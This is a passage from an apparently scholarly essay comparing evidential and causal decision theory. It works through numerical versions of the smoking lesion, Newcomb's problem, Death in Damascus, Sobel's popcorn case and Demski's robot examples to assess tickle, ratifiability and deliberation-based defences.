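| No craving, smoke | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| No craving, abstain | 3,500 | 490 | 14% |

Smokers as a whole still have a cancer rate of 42% and abstainers 18%, but the difference disappears among people with the craving and among people without it. For someone with the craving, smoking is worth 1 − 4.6 = −3.6 and abstaining −4.6. For someone without it, the values are −0.4 and −1.4. EDT therefore recommends smoking in both cases. The craving is evidence of a higher cancer risk, but the agent already has that evidence when it chooses.

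Knowing about the craving removes the correlation between smoking and the gene because the gene influences smoking only through the craving, even though the craving is not a certain sign of the gene. A twitch that 90% of carriers and 10% of others have, but that plays no part in whether people smoke, would be exactly as good a sign of the gene. Yet among people with the twitch, about 49% of smokers and 38% of abstainers get cancer, because whether they smoke is still further evidence about the gene. Smoking is then worth −3.9 and abstaining −3.8, so EDT narrowly recommends abstaining.

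To remove the correlation, a sign that plays no part in causing the act has to be much more reliable than one that does. Huttegger's example is a tickle in the left little finger that an agent facing Newcomb's problem feels exactly when the million is in the box. The agent can tell from the tickle whether the million is there, so the act provides no further evidence.

Now let the gene also act directly, so that among people with the craving, 95% of carriers and 50% of others smoke. The 4,000 people with the craving divide as follows:

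| | Carriers | Others | Cancers | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 3,420 | 200 | 1,730 | about 48% |
| Abstain | 180 | 200 | 110 | about 29% |

Conditioning on the craving and the act now gives smoking a value of about −3.8 and abstaining about −2.9, so EDT again advises abstaining. The interventional values are still −3.6 and −4.6, because forcing someone with the craving to smoke or abstain leaves the risk at 46%.

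A weaker direct influence would not change the choice. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, EDT recommends abstaining only when smokers' risk of cancer exceeds abstainers' by more than 10 percentage points. If 90% of carriers and 80% of others with the craving smoked, the risks would be about 46% for smokers and 43% for abstainers. The conditional values would be slightly wrong, but smoking would still have the higher value.

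### Agents who do not know their own desires

The second premise has attracted at least as much criticism as the first. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) lists the philosopher David Lewis among the critics who argue that such defences fail. Lewis objected in 1981 that the defence covers at most ideally rational agents who know their own minds, but less rational or self-aware people also have to make decisions and can choose well or badly. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) quotes Eells as saying that a decision theory should preferably apply to less sophisticated agents too.

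Huttegger replies that the debate is about the best version of each theory, so it is fair to consider an agent that has all the available information. This is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it does not help an agent whose self-knowledge is incomplete.

In the town where the gene influences smoking only through the craving, EDT can recommend smoking even if self-knowledge is imperfect, but fairly good self-knowledge is not enough. Suppose that people's impressions of whether they have the craving are right 90% of the time, with errors that are independent of everything else. Among those who believe they have it, 45.5% of smokers and 32% of abstainers get cancer. The difference is more than 10 points, so EDT recommends abstaining. If the impressions are right 95% of the time, the difference falls to about 8 points and EDT recommends smoking.

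A different reply is that nobody can apply a decision theory without knowing their own beliefs and desires. Ahmed suggests this in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* while defending EDT. Schwarz calls the suggestion confused in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a commentary on the book. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best by its actual beliefs and desires, and an agent could always do so without being able to say what they are, much as people speak grammatically without knowing the rules.

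Ahmed also proposes that deliberation supplies the missing knowledge. As people decide to smoke, they become confident that they will, and so learn that they have the desire. Schwarz answers that this knowledge comes too late. Once people are certain they will smoke, they learn nothing from smoking, but they have already decided, and the conditional value of abstaining is no longer defined. While they are undecided and only fairly confident that they will smoke, they would still learn something bad from doing it.

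Ahmed has another argument, which doesn't require you to know all your desires. Suppose EDT recommends abstaining, and you know that smoking would be worse news and that you would abstain only for that reason. If you then abstain, you learn that you respond to bad news as EDT recommends, but you learn nothing about your genes. Smoking would therefore not be worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

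To test this argument, Schwarz fills in the details of the gene example. Suppose the gene gives people such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and you can't tell how strong your desire is. Everyone acts rationally by EDT's standard. Carriers smoke because they want to so much, and others abstain because smoking would be a sign of cancer. EDT tells you to abstain and CDT tells you to smoke. Ahmed's contradiction doesn't arise, because you don't know how much you want to smoke and so can't know whether smoking would be bad news overall. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, but he notes that, according to many psychological theories, people act on desires they don't know about.

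### Slips between choice and act

Even an agent that knows its own mind perfectly may fail to do what it has chosen. In a case by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, two prisoners who think very much alike must each decide whether to confess. Each may slip, confessing after deciding to stay silent or the reverse, and their tendencies to slip are also correlated. Armendt points out that knowing one's beliefs and desires removes the correlation between the prisoners' choices but not between their slips, so each prisoner's act is still evidence of what the other does.

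To get from choices to acts, Eells's argument needs a premise about slips. Armendt calls the natural one *symmetric fallibility*. Let s be the state the agent cares about but can't influence, such as having the gene. The condition is

P(do a, choose not-a, R, s) = P(do not-a, choose a, R, s),

and likewise when s is false. It requires slips in each direction to be equally likely within each state.

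Eells and Sober defend a similar condition. They hold that standards of rational choice are not appropriate to a problem if the agent expects slips to bring the act into line with the correlation however the deliberation goes. Armendt accepts this when slips make the act inevitable. But slips can favor one act over another and still leave the choice considerable influence over what the agent does. Even if these standards can be more or less appropriate to a problem, EDT would still fail in some problems where they are appropriate to a considerable degree.

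Suppose that half the people with the craving decide to smoke and half decide to abstain, whether or not they carry the gene. Everyone who decides to smoke does so. Of those who decide to abstain, carriers give in 90% of the time and non-carriers never do. As a result, among people with the craving, 95% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers smoke, the same rates as when the gene acted directly.

| Option as the agent describes it | Cancer risk | Conditional value |
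|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 48% | −3.8 |
| Abstain | 29% | −2.9 |
| Decide to smoke | 46% | −3.60 |
| Decide to abstain | 46% | −3.79 |

If the options are smoking and abstaining, EDT prefers abstaining. If they are deciding to smoke and deciding to abstain, EDT prefers deciding to smoke, as CDT does. Deciding to abstain is worth 0.81 − 4.6, because 81% of the people who decide to abstain smoke anyway. Ahmed uses the second pair of options, because in van Fraassen's kind of case the agent can only *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene, and Schwarz agrees.

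This answer resembles recording a self-driving program's commands instead of the car's movements, because in both cases the agent has to assign values to what it controls. The answer fails if the gene influences the decision itself by a route the agent can't observe.

### Causes that act on the decision rule

A choice depends on a person's beliefs and desires and on the rule they use to act on them, and a gene could influence that rule. Suppose that among people with the craving, 95% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers reason like causal decision theorists and smoke, while the rest follow EDT and abstain. Even if everyone knows their own desires and follows their rule without error, the risks are again 48% for smokers and 29% for abstainers, because the choice shows which rule a person follows and the rule is evidence of the gene.

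An evidentialist can reply that a self-aware agent also knows which rule it follows. People who know that they follow EDT would then put their risk at 29% before choosing. Their choice would not change that estimate, so smoking would be the better choice under EDT. But this contradicts the statistics, in which followers of EDT abstain. The statistics could only come from people who followed EDT without taking this knowledge into account, so they would be a poor guide for someone who does.

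The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* develops this point about whom the statistics describe with an example in which people with a good gene or a bad one must press one of two buttons. In the example, 90% of people with the good gene press button A without thinking, and 10% of people with the bad gene press it because they have reasoned that doing so is a good sign. Anyone who presses A because of this reasoning must therefore have the bad gene. What pressing A indicates about an agent's gene depends on why people like that agent press it, which the correlation alone does not show.

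Unlike Eells, though, the post accepts EDT's unwelcome advice when the correlation also holds among people who know about it and think it through. It concludes that the tickle defence doesn't apply to the standard medical case and that EDT is right to avoid the act there. It argues that someone who "chooses" the good gene this way does no more than someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In both cases, the choice doesn't change the past but is compatible only with a better one.

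### Sobel's popcorn problem

According to Sobel, EDT could still recommend the wrong act even if all these difficulties had answers and a self-aware agent always ended up regarding the things it can't influence as independent of its act.

In his example, you are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that it has sold out. You are also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. You are highly suggestible, so you expect to go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences you. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn.

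To put numbers on this, suppose that over 1,000 such evenings the records would be:

| | Popcorn available | None left |
|---|---|---|
| You go | 48 | 2 |
| You stay | 2 | 948 |

Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −1 if you miss popcorn and 0 otherwise. There is popcorn on only 5% of evenings, so intervening gives going a value of 0.5 − 9.5 = −9 and staying a value of about 0. But there is popcorn on 96% of the evenings when you go, so conditioning gives going a value of 9.6 − 0.4 = 9.2.

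Eells describes a rational agent that, as it deliberates, notices which way it is inclined, updates its beliefs, and recalculates until nothing changes. In the cinema, EDT's first calculation favours going. As you become convinced that you will go, you also become convinced that there is popcorn. At the end, the probability of popcorn is about 96% whether you go or stay, so your act is no longer evidence about it. Going is then worth 9.2 and staying about −1, so you go, even though the counter is empty.

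This can't happen in the smoking example, because smoking is better by 1 with or without the gene. Once the act and the gene are independent, smoking is better whatever the probability of the gene. In the cinema example, neither option is better in both cases, so the right choice depends on the probability the agent has when the correlation disappears. Sobel thinks philosophers would never have tried the tickle defence if they had noticed earlier that Newcomb's problem is special in this respect.

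Evidentialists can answer that going because of a calculation differs from going because of the signal. If you can tell the difference, your calculation is no evidence that the word is on the screen. The probability of popcorn then stays near 5%, and EDT recommends staying in your seat. This answer again relies on the second premise. Because the signal works below the level of awareness, an agent might be unable to rule out its influence on the calculation, and then it could not give this answer.

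### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, tried changing the theory instead of relying on a self-aware agent. In the 1983 edition of his book *The Logic of Decision*, he considers the rule that one should make *ratifiable* decisions. Let a* be the decision to do a, as distinct from doing it. An act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*),

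where V(b | a*) is the expected utility of ending up doing b given a final decision to do a. As Sobel reports, Jeffrey also put the rule more romantically: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

In the version without correlated slips, the two prisoners each serve four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each is almost certain that the other will make the same choice. Ordinary EDT therefore recommends silence, because the expected sentence is about one year given silence and about four given confession.

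| | Value of confessing | Value of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Given a decision to confess | −4 | −10 |
| Given a decision to stay silent | 0 | −1 |

Once a prisoner supposes that the decision is final, the other prisoner's behaviour is settled and the act adds no information about it. Confessing is better whatever the other does, so it is the only ratifiable act, and CDT also recommends it.

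Like the craving in the smoking example, the decision lies between the common cause and the act, so conditioning on it blocks the path from one to the other. Ratifiability therefore has the same weakness when the common cause also influences what happens after the decision. If the prisoners' slips are correlated, a prisoner who decides to confess but stays silent can expect the other to have stayed silent too, and staying silent is then the only ratifiable act. Abstaining is ratifiable for a similar reason in the smoking example with slips. Among people who have decided to abstain, those who smoke anyway all have the gene, so smoking is worth −4 and abstaining about −2.9.

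Jeffrey gave up the rule because of van Fraassen's case. Sobel doubts that the case is realistic, since the things that stop people from carrying out a final decision, such as a stroke or a traffic accident, rarely happen to two prisoners together. He thinks the cinema is a better counterexample. If you have decided to go, an accident on the way would not be evidence about the popcorn, so going is ratifiable. If you have decided to stay and find yourself going anyway, the signal is probably the reason. Going then looks better than staying, so staying is not ratifiable, although you are nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

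### One box or two?

If self-knowledge removes the correlation between smoking and the gene, it might also remove the correlation between the agent's choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Eells thinks it does, and that an agent who follows EDT then correctly takes both boxes. As Huttegger explains the argument, some feature of the agent must allow the predictor to forecast the choice. If that feature affects the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, the agent can know about it too.

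Whether this is right depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. Suppose that half of all people are inclined to take one box, that 90% of these do so, and that 90% of the others take both. The predictor reads people's inclinations and puts the million in the opaque box for everyone inclined to take one box. The million is then there for 90% of those who take one box and 10% of those who take both, the same figures as in Huttegger's version of the problem. But these figures are irrelevant to an agent who knows its own inclination. If it is inclined to take one box, the million is certainly there, and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is inclined to take both, the million is certainly not there, and taking both is worth $1,000 instead of nothing, so EDT takes both boxes either way.

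Now suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time among people with *each* inclination, perhaps because it can model how they will deliberate. Knowing one's inclination then removes none of the correlation, so EDT still takes one box. Eells would say that a fully informed agent knows more than its inclination, and that at the end of deliberation it knows everything the predictor relied on. Jeffrey likewise held that an agent acts on its final beliefs and desires rather than its initial ones. Skyrms and Huttegger use dynamic models to examine whether deliberation reliably ends in such a state.

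Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for smoking but rejects the general claim that deliberating agents should regard their acts as independent of the past. That claim would make EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, discusses what Ahmed considers the best argument for it. According to this argument, "What will I do?" and "What should I do?" are the same question for a deliberating agent. A gambling addict's past lapses are no reason to gamble, so the addict should also ignore them when asking "What will I do?" Ahmed replies that "I will" can express a prediction or an intention, and that such evidence is irrelevant only to the intention. Schwarz agrees that the claim is unmotivated, since the hypothesis that a predictor expects you to take one box makes it likely that you will without giving you any reason to.

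Ahmed holds that the realistic cases in which EDT and CDT disagree are versions of the prisoners' dilemma, where EDT recommends cooperating and neither answer is obviously wrong. Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's problem itself could be made fairly realistic. In this version, someone gives you a pill that prevents you from forming memories for a few minutes and offers you a clear box with $10 and a closed one, with the contents going to your favourite charity. You are told that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the closed box contains $1,000 if you took only that box then. The two choices are linked because the same person thinks the same problem through twice, not because of a gene or craving, so an agent could know its desires well and still learn about yesterday's choice from today's.

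Huw Price's defense of EDT leaves less room for such cases. He understands causation from the viewpoint of an agent who is deciding what to do. Such an agent treats its act as a free choice rather than a symptom of its condition, so its probabilities given the act do not include the correlation with the gene. Vassend notes that Price even regards causal probability as a kind of evidential probability. Schwarz reports that, in Newcomb's problem, Price holds that anyone who believes the contents of the box depend evidentially on the choice must also believe they depend on it causally. EDT and CDT would then never really disagree. But then no agent could accept the standard description of the problem, in which the choice is strong evidence about the contents but has no causal influence on them, and Schwarz finds that description perfectly intelligible.

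Price's agent treats its own choice like the coin toss that assigned people in the town to smoke or abstain. This gives the right answer if the choice really is independent of the gene, given what the agent knows. But if 95% of carriers with the craving smoke and 50% of others do, the agent's probabilities will not match the frequencies among people in its position, however free the choice feels. *Egan and Agents* explicitly proposes departing from such frequencies. It suggests that agents who can tell that EDT would mislead them should adopt "fictive" conditional probabilities when deciding, and adds that this also works with Price's defence.

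### Does EDT borrow its causal knowledge?

Causal decision theorists suspect that all these repairs rely on causal knowledge, which EDT was meant to do without. Vassend argues that evidentialists who appeal to tickles or final decisions are, in effect, conditioning on confounders. The craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so conditioning on it removes the same correlation as conditioning on the gene. The twitch supports his point. It is as strongly correlated with the gene as the craving is, but the craving is better to condition on because of its place in the causal graph.

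An evidentialist can accept this description without giving up much. The agent should condition on everything it knows, including the craving and the twitch, and it doesn't need to know which of them matters. But it does need the right conditional probabilities, which are harder to get without knowing some causes.

Vassend's main argument is that EDT misses some causal reasoning even when it conditions on every confounder. His example is a computer that works most of the time. If you know nothing about computers, you should leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how well it works and tampering will probably make it worse. He models such a machine as two parts, U and X, each with two possible states. The machine works when the states match. U is equally likely to be in either state, and X copies it, say, 90% of the time.

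If you leave the machine alone, it works with a probability of 90%. If you force X into either state, it no longer follows U, and the machine works half the time. In CDT, leaving the machine alone means leaving its causal graph and its probabilities as they were, so both of the following claims are true:

- leaving it alone does not change the probability that it works;
- each way of interfering lowers that probability.

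In EDT, these claims naturally become P(works | leave alone) = P(works) and P(works | interfere) < P(works) for each way of interfering. But P(works) is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each act is. If you were equally likely to leave the machine alone, force X into one state, or force it into the other, P(works) would be (90% + 50% + 50%)/3, or about 63%. Leaving the machine alone would then raise the probability that it works to 90%. Conditioning on confounders makes no difference, because the act and outcome have no hidden common causes.

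In trying to prove the conflict, Vassend assumes only that some assignment of probabilities to an agent's own acts would fit its other beliefs, not that the agent actually makes one. The proof multiplies each inequality by the probability of the relevant act, and the inequality stays strict only if that probability is above zero. An agent certain that it would leave the machine alone could therefore hold both claims. The conflict arises for agents that think they might interfere, though that includes most agents that are still deciding.

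One objection is that EDT still gets the right answer, because with conditional probabilities of 90%, 50% and 50% it recommends leaving the machine alone. Vassend replies that the agent arrives at these figures by comparing two sets of probabilities, one for the machine by itself and one for the machine together with the agent's acts, and that the difference between them is causal. If evidentialists may use any causal reasoning to arrive at their conditional probabilities, they could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)). They would then have no need for tickles, and EDT would no longer disagree with CDT.

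Evidentialists could instead reject the first claim and accept that leaving the computer alone is good news. Vassend thinks the drawback is that your beliefs about the computer would then depend on your beliefs about yourself, even if you only wanted to know how reliable it is. If your computer has failed about once every three weeks, you would naturally put the probability that it works next week at 2/3. But if there is a 10% chance that you will tamper with it, which would lower the probability to 1/3, your overall figure has to be about 63%.

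That is an awkward way to think about computers, but it doesn't lead to a wrong choice. The argument is about how an agent justifies its conditional probabilities, and it matters most to an agent that has never interfered and has to predict what would happen if it did. An agent that had chosen at random whether to interfere with such machines could get the figures of 90%, 50% and 50% from its own records, without a causal model.

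## Formal models of deliberation and of agents ignorant of themselves

Eells's defence of EDT works only for agents that know their own beliefs and desires before they act. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process with explicit rules to find out whether it could give an agent this knowledge. In Newcomb's problem, deliberation could remove nearly all of the correlation between the choice and the prediction without making EDT and CDT agree.

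### How deliberation can stall

In Skyrms's model, as Huttegger explains it, x is the agent's current probability that it will take both boxes. x rises if taking both has the higher conditional value, falls if taking one does, and stays the same if the values are equal.

Let d be the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box, minus its probability given that the agent takes both. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000 × d − 1,000 dollars more than taking both, so the agent leans towards one box whenever d is above 0.001.

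With probabilities of 90% and 10%, d is 0.8. If d stayed the same during deliberation, x would fall to zero and the agent would take one box. But if Eells is right, d should shrink as the agent learns about itself. Skyrms assumed that d goes to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. For example, d could be 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when the agent is completely undecided and zero when it is certain.

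An undecided agent leans towards taking one box, so x falls, and d eventually falls with it. When x reaches about 0.03%, d is 0.001, the two acts have the same value, and deliberation stops. If x fell any further, taking both boxes would have the higher value and x would rise again. In Skyrms's words, the agent is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The agent becomes certain of taking both boxes only if it starts out more than 99.97% sure that it will.

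The theories still disagree at this point, because EDT rates the two acts as equally good while CDT rates taking both as $1,000 better.

### Letting the agent keep learning

Eells replied by giving the agent an urgency to decide, which pushes it out of indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of the agent's preferences, so adding it amounts to a new decision theory. Huttegger instead keeps Skyrms's rule for x and changes the assumption about d. In Skyrms's model, the agent learns about itself only by becoming surer of its choice, but an agent could know its own mind completely and still be undecided. Huttegger therefore assumes that d keeps shrinking as long as the agent deliberates, whatever x is, and stays at zero if it gets there.

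Suppose d starts at 0.8 and halves at every step. After nine halvings, d is about 0.0016, so taking one box still has the higher value and x is still falling. After the tenth, d is about 0.0008 and x starts to rise, and it keeps rising until the agent is certain to take both boxes, as CDT recommends. A tie between the acts no longer stops deliberation, because d keeps shrinking. The agent reaches the same decision from any starting point short of certainty, however quickly it learns.

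This agreement depends on d shrinking towards zero, which the model assumes and does not prove. Deliberation brings in no new observations, so if the predictor has been right about 90% of the people who thought the problem through to the end, it is hard to see why an agent should let d fall. Huttegger accepts that deliberation can miss things, for instance if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. Such an agent lacks what Huttegger calls integrity, because something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. This is awkward for CDT too, because a CDT agent in this position takes both boxes without believing that its reasons determine what it does, and so may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

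How much self-knowledge the agent needs for EDT and CDT to agree depends on the stakes. In Newcomb's problem, they agree once d is below 0.1 percentage points, because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. In the smoking example, the threshold was 10 points. Imperfect deliberation is therefore much more likely to bring agreement in medical cases than in Newcomb's problem.

### Death in Damascus

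In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. Saira Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* applies Huttegger's model to a problem where neither act is better in every case. Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. He will be in either Damascus or Aleppo, and he is very good at predicting where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost.

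| Where Death waits | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0 | 9 |
| Aleppo | 10 | −1 |

Let p be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and q the probability that he is there if she flees. Staying is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so the two are equal when p + q = 0.9.

If Death is right 99% of the time, p is 0.01 and q is 0.99. EDT then recommends staying, which is worth 0.1, while fleeing is worth −0.9. CDT gives no stable advice. As Tereza becomes surer that she will stay, she becomes surer that Death will be in Damascus, which makes fleeing look better. The reverse happens as she becomes surer that she will flee. Some causal decision theorists recommend choosing at random, with the probability of fleeing set so that the two acts are equally good. Khan gives this probability as 0.474, but these payoffs and a reliability of 99% give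 about 0.449.

Suppose that deliberation brings p and q together. Khan thinks it plausible that they meet at their midpoint, since Tereza has no reason to trust one figure more than the other. One then rises by as much as the other falls, so their sum never changes. If the sum starts above 0.9, staying is better throughout and she becomes certain to stay. If it starts below 0.9, say because p is 0.01 and q is 0.8, she becomes certain to flee. To reach CDT's random choice, p and q would have to change by unequal amounts and meet at exactly the right moment.

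But meeting in the middle has an odd result. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.99, Tereza ends up certain that she will stay, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that Death will be in Damascus, even though she knows he is almost always right.

Khan's general test does not depend on this detail. The test is whether the two acts would tie at some probability of Death being in Aleppo, once the choice was no longer evidence. If there is no such probability, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses the same act however independence is reached. Otherwise, the act can depend on how it is reached. Sobel's popcorn problem also has such a tie, which is why someone who deliberates could end up at an empty counter.

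### Robots that do not know what they want

An agent might also lack self-knowledge because of how it is built. The AI researcher Abram Demski considers this case in a 2017 post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. The post starts from the idea that CDT and EDT can differ only if the agent fails to observe some parent of its decision. This also follows from Schulte and Poupart's lemmas. On this view, CDT corrects EDT's mistake by cutting the links that the missing observation would have screened off.

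In the post, Demski looks for an example that avoids a common objection to the smoking gene story, that people who followed EDT would not produce its statistics. The agents are robots with two parts. One holds the robot's beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each action. The first part has no information about the utility function and can't observe the calculation, so the robot acts on its desires without knowing what they are. Demski admits that this design is bad but doesn't think it is unrealistic.

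Smoking is worth +10 to half of the robots, the smoke-lovers, and −1 to the rest. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots know all of this but don't know which type they are.

Suppose that the robots follow EDT, except that each sometimes smokes as an experiment, with a small probability ε. Robots that dislike smoking have no other reason to do it, so they smoke with probability ε. Let smoke-lovers smoke with probability kε. Then a fraction k/(k + 1) of smokers are smoke-lovers, as are about half of abstainers. For a smoke-lover, the conditional values are

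smoking: 10 − 100 × k/(k + 1)

abstaining: about −50.

These are equal when k = 1.5. If smoke-lovers smoked less often than this, smoking would be weaker evidence of being on the list, and more of them would smoke. If they smoked more often, the stronger evidence would deter them. They therefore settle at smoking 1.5ε of the time. With 100,000 robots of each type and ε = 0.1%, about 150 smoke-lovers and 100 other robots smoke. The hunter destroys 60% of smokers and 50% of abstainers, and this 10-point difference cancels the pleasure of smoking.

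Under CDT, a smoke-lover estimates a 50% risk of being destroyed whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. This is the better choice because the hunter destroys every smoke-lover anyway, and smoking leaves it with −90 instead of −100. The correlation in this example comes from robots that follow EDT, so the usual objection doesn't apply.

EDT makes this mistake only if the agent has no access to the missing input. A commenter on the post described an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success seems to be 50%, but the agent can first do a calculation that subtracts 10 from its payoff and revises that estimate to either 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that EDT would recommend trying without the calculation, because agents who try are mostly those whose calculation gave 99%.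 Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation. Agents who try without calculating fail half the time, so trying is worth −450. Calculating first is worth 34.5, and both theories recommend it.

### Evidence that an intervention throws away

Johannes Treutlein replied to the post with different payoffs, under which CDT does worse than EDT. The robots no longer care whether the hunter destroys them. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking, but then falls ill and loses 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. Other robots get −100 from smoking. A robot that abstains gets 0, whichever kind it is.

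Under CDT, a smoke-lover values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. Under EDT, it reasons that only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, and the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. It therefore values smoking at about +10 and smokes. EDT does better here because the hunter does come for every smoke-lover.

However, this reasoning works only if smoke-lovers already smoke much more often than other robots. If all the robots smoked only as an experiment, half of the smokers would be smoke-lovers. EDT would then also value smoking at −40, and no smoke-lover would start. EDT gives smoking a positive value only if smoke-lovers make up more than 90% of smokers, which means they smoke more than nine times as often as the others. Under EDT, smoke-lovers could therefore end up either smoking or not smoking.

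Demski later gave a more everyday example. A football fan can never remember their favourite team, but nearly always picks that team's mug when buying on impulse. Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and the impulse is right 95% of the time. Conditioning on buying a mug gives 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. Intervening to make the fan buy a particular mug cuts the link between the favourite team and the choice. Each mug then has a 25% chance of being the right one and is worth 2.5 − 7.5 = −5. CDT therefore recommends buying nothing, because its calculation leaves out what the fan's choice would reveal about their favourite team.

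The value of −5 would be correct if something other than the fan's impulse picked the mug. But the fan can let the impulse pick it. If the option is "buy whichever mug I reach for", an intervention on the decision to buy leaves the link from the favourite team to the mug in place, and CDT also gives a value of 9. The mistake is to intervene on the wrong variable. In the forest with the two bears, Rezende and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by intervening on the policy instead of fixing the actions in advance.

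Treutlein's robots could do the same, because the part that calculates values has the utility function. It could follow the policy of smoking if the robot loves smoking and abstaining otherwise. By a smoke-lover's utilities, this policy is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, more than always abstaining.

Demski suggested another repair, a form of Jeffrey's ratifiability, in which the agent chooses an act that is still the best intervention after conditioning on having chosen it. Every mug passes, since choosing a mug is evidence that it is the right one. But buying nothing also passes, because a fan who has decided against a mug learns nothing about their favourite team. The rule therefore allows the right choice but does not require it.

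Another commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* argued that CDT's answer to Treutlein's problem is correct given what the agent knows. A magic sword, for example, might guide good people to heroic deeds but make evil people itch for the rest of their lives. If half of all people are evil and you can't tell which kind you are, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone, even if you are in fact good. You might conclude that you are good from a warm feeling when you imagine wielding it, but that feeling is extra information, much like Eells's tickle, and the robots have no such information.

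Treutlein argues that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. A smoke-lover is unsure of its type when it estimates its chance of being destroyed, but it values the outcomes using only a smoke-lover's utilities. If each robot also averaged over both types' utilities, it would value smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. All the robots would then do the same thing for the same reasons, so their choices would not be evidence of their types, and EDT and CDT would agree. In both robot examples, then, EDT and CDT disagree because the robot's desires affect its calculation but not its beliefs.

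### Agents that know their own probabilities

Demski also argued that an agent needs to know much less about itself than Eells required. It has to know just the probability that it will choose each act, as long as only this probability and pure chance determine the act. Conditioning and intervening then give the same value by the balancing property of propensities, provided that every act has a probability above zero.

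Suppose the smoking robots knew their own probabilities. A robot that knew it smoked 0.15% of the time, instead of 0.1%, would know that it was a smoke-lover. It would expect the hunter whatever it did, so it would value smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. It would therefore start smoking at every opportunity, and it could still infer from its new probability that it was a smoke-lover. EDT and CDT would then both recommend smoking.

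Approximate knowledge can be enough, but its relative error has to be small. The probabilities 0.1% and 0.15% differ by only 0.05 percentage points, but the second is 1.5 times the first, and that difference makes smoking bad news for a robot that can't tell them apart. Demski's version of the argument for agents with imperfect self-knowledge therefore limits the ratio between the agent's estimate and the true probability.

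### When chance does not settle the act

Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, says the hardest assumption to swallow is that nothing influences the act except the agent's choice probabilities and chance that is independent of everything else that matters.

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem tosses a coin to decide between taking one box and taking both. If the predictor knows that the agent will toss a coin but can't foresee the result, the $1,000,000 is equally likely to be in the opaque box however the coin lands. Taking both boxes then has the higher value whether we condition on the action or intervene on it. If the predictor can foresee the result, conditioning gives a value of $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

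Even a small failure of the assumption can make EDT and CDT disagree. Suppose the predictor foresees the toss 1% of the time and otherwise fills the box with probability one half. The probability of the million is then 50.5% given one box and 49.5% given both. This difference is ten times the threshold of 0.1 percentage points, so EDT recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both.

The same issue comes up in a debate about Death in Damascus. Ahmed assumes that Death can't foresee a coin toss but can foresee whatever breaks the tie for an undecided agent. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, whether or not the agent flees. An agent that CDT leaves undecided then always dies, while one that tosses a coin averages 5. Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that something has to break the tie, and that to the agent it will look like chance. In William Harper's phrase, the agent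 has "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". If Death can't foresee the tie-breaker either, the undecided agent also averages 5. The argument against CDT therefore depends on Death being able to foresee the tie-breaker but not the coin toss.

A program that uses a random number generator can nearly meet the assumption, provided nothing else that matters depends on the generator's output. The assumption fails if a predictor has the seed, or if faults that change the program's actions also affect the outcome.

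Demski defends the assumption mainly by arguing that an agent learns what causes what by experimenting. If a predictor foresaw even the agent's random choices, the agent would find the box full whenever it took one box, and would conclude that its choice fills the box. The interventional values it learned would then match the conditional ones. Demski concedes that this defence is not very strong. CDT and EDT would agree only because the agent had learned the wrong causal graph.

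Demski also proposes a more general principle, that an agent should not be able to systematically correct its predictions of what its actions would bring about. Imagine a game in which you win by matching pennies, but your opponent sees your coin before moving. Suppose an agent believes that whichever side it doesn't play would have won. Not knowing which side it will play, it expects to win half the time, but it always loses. If it could get 1/4 of a win by sitting out, it would still keep playing. An EDT agent would expect to lose and would sit out. (The post says that the EDT agent would keep playing, but its figures show that this should be the CDT agent.)

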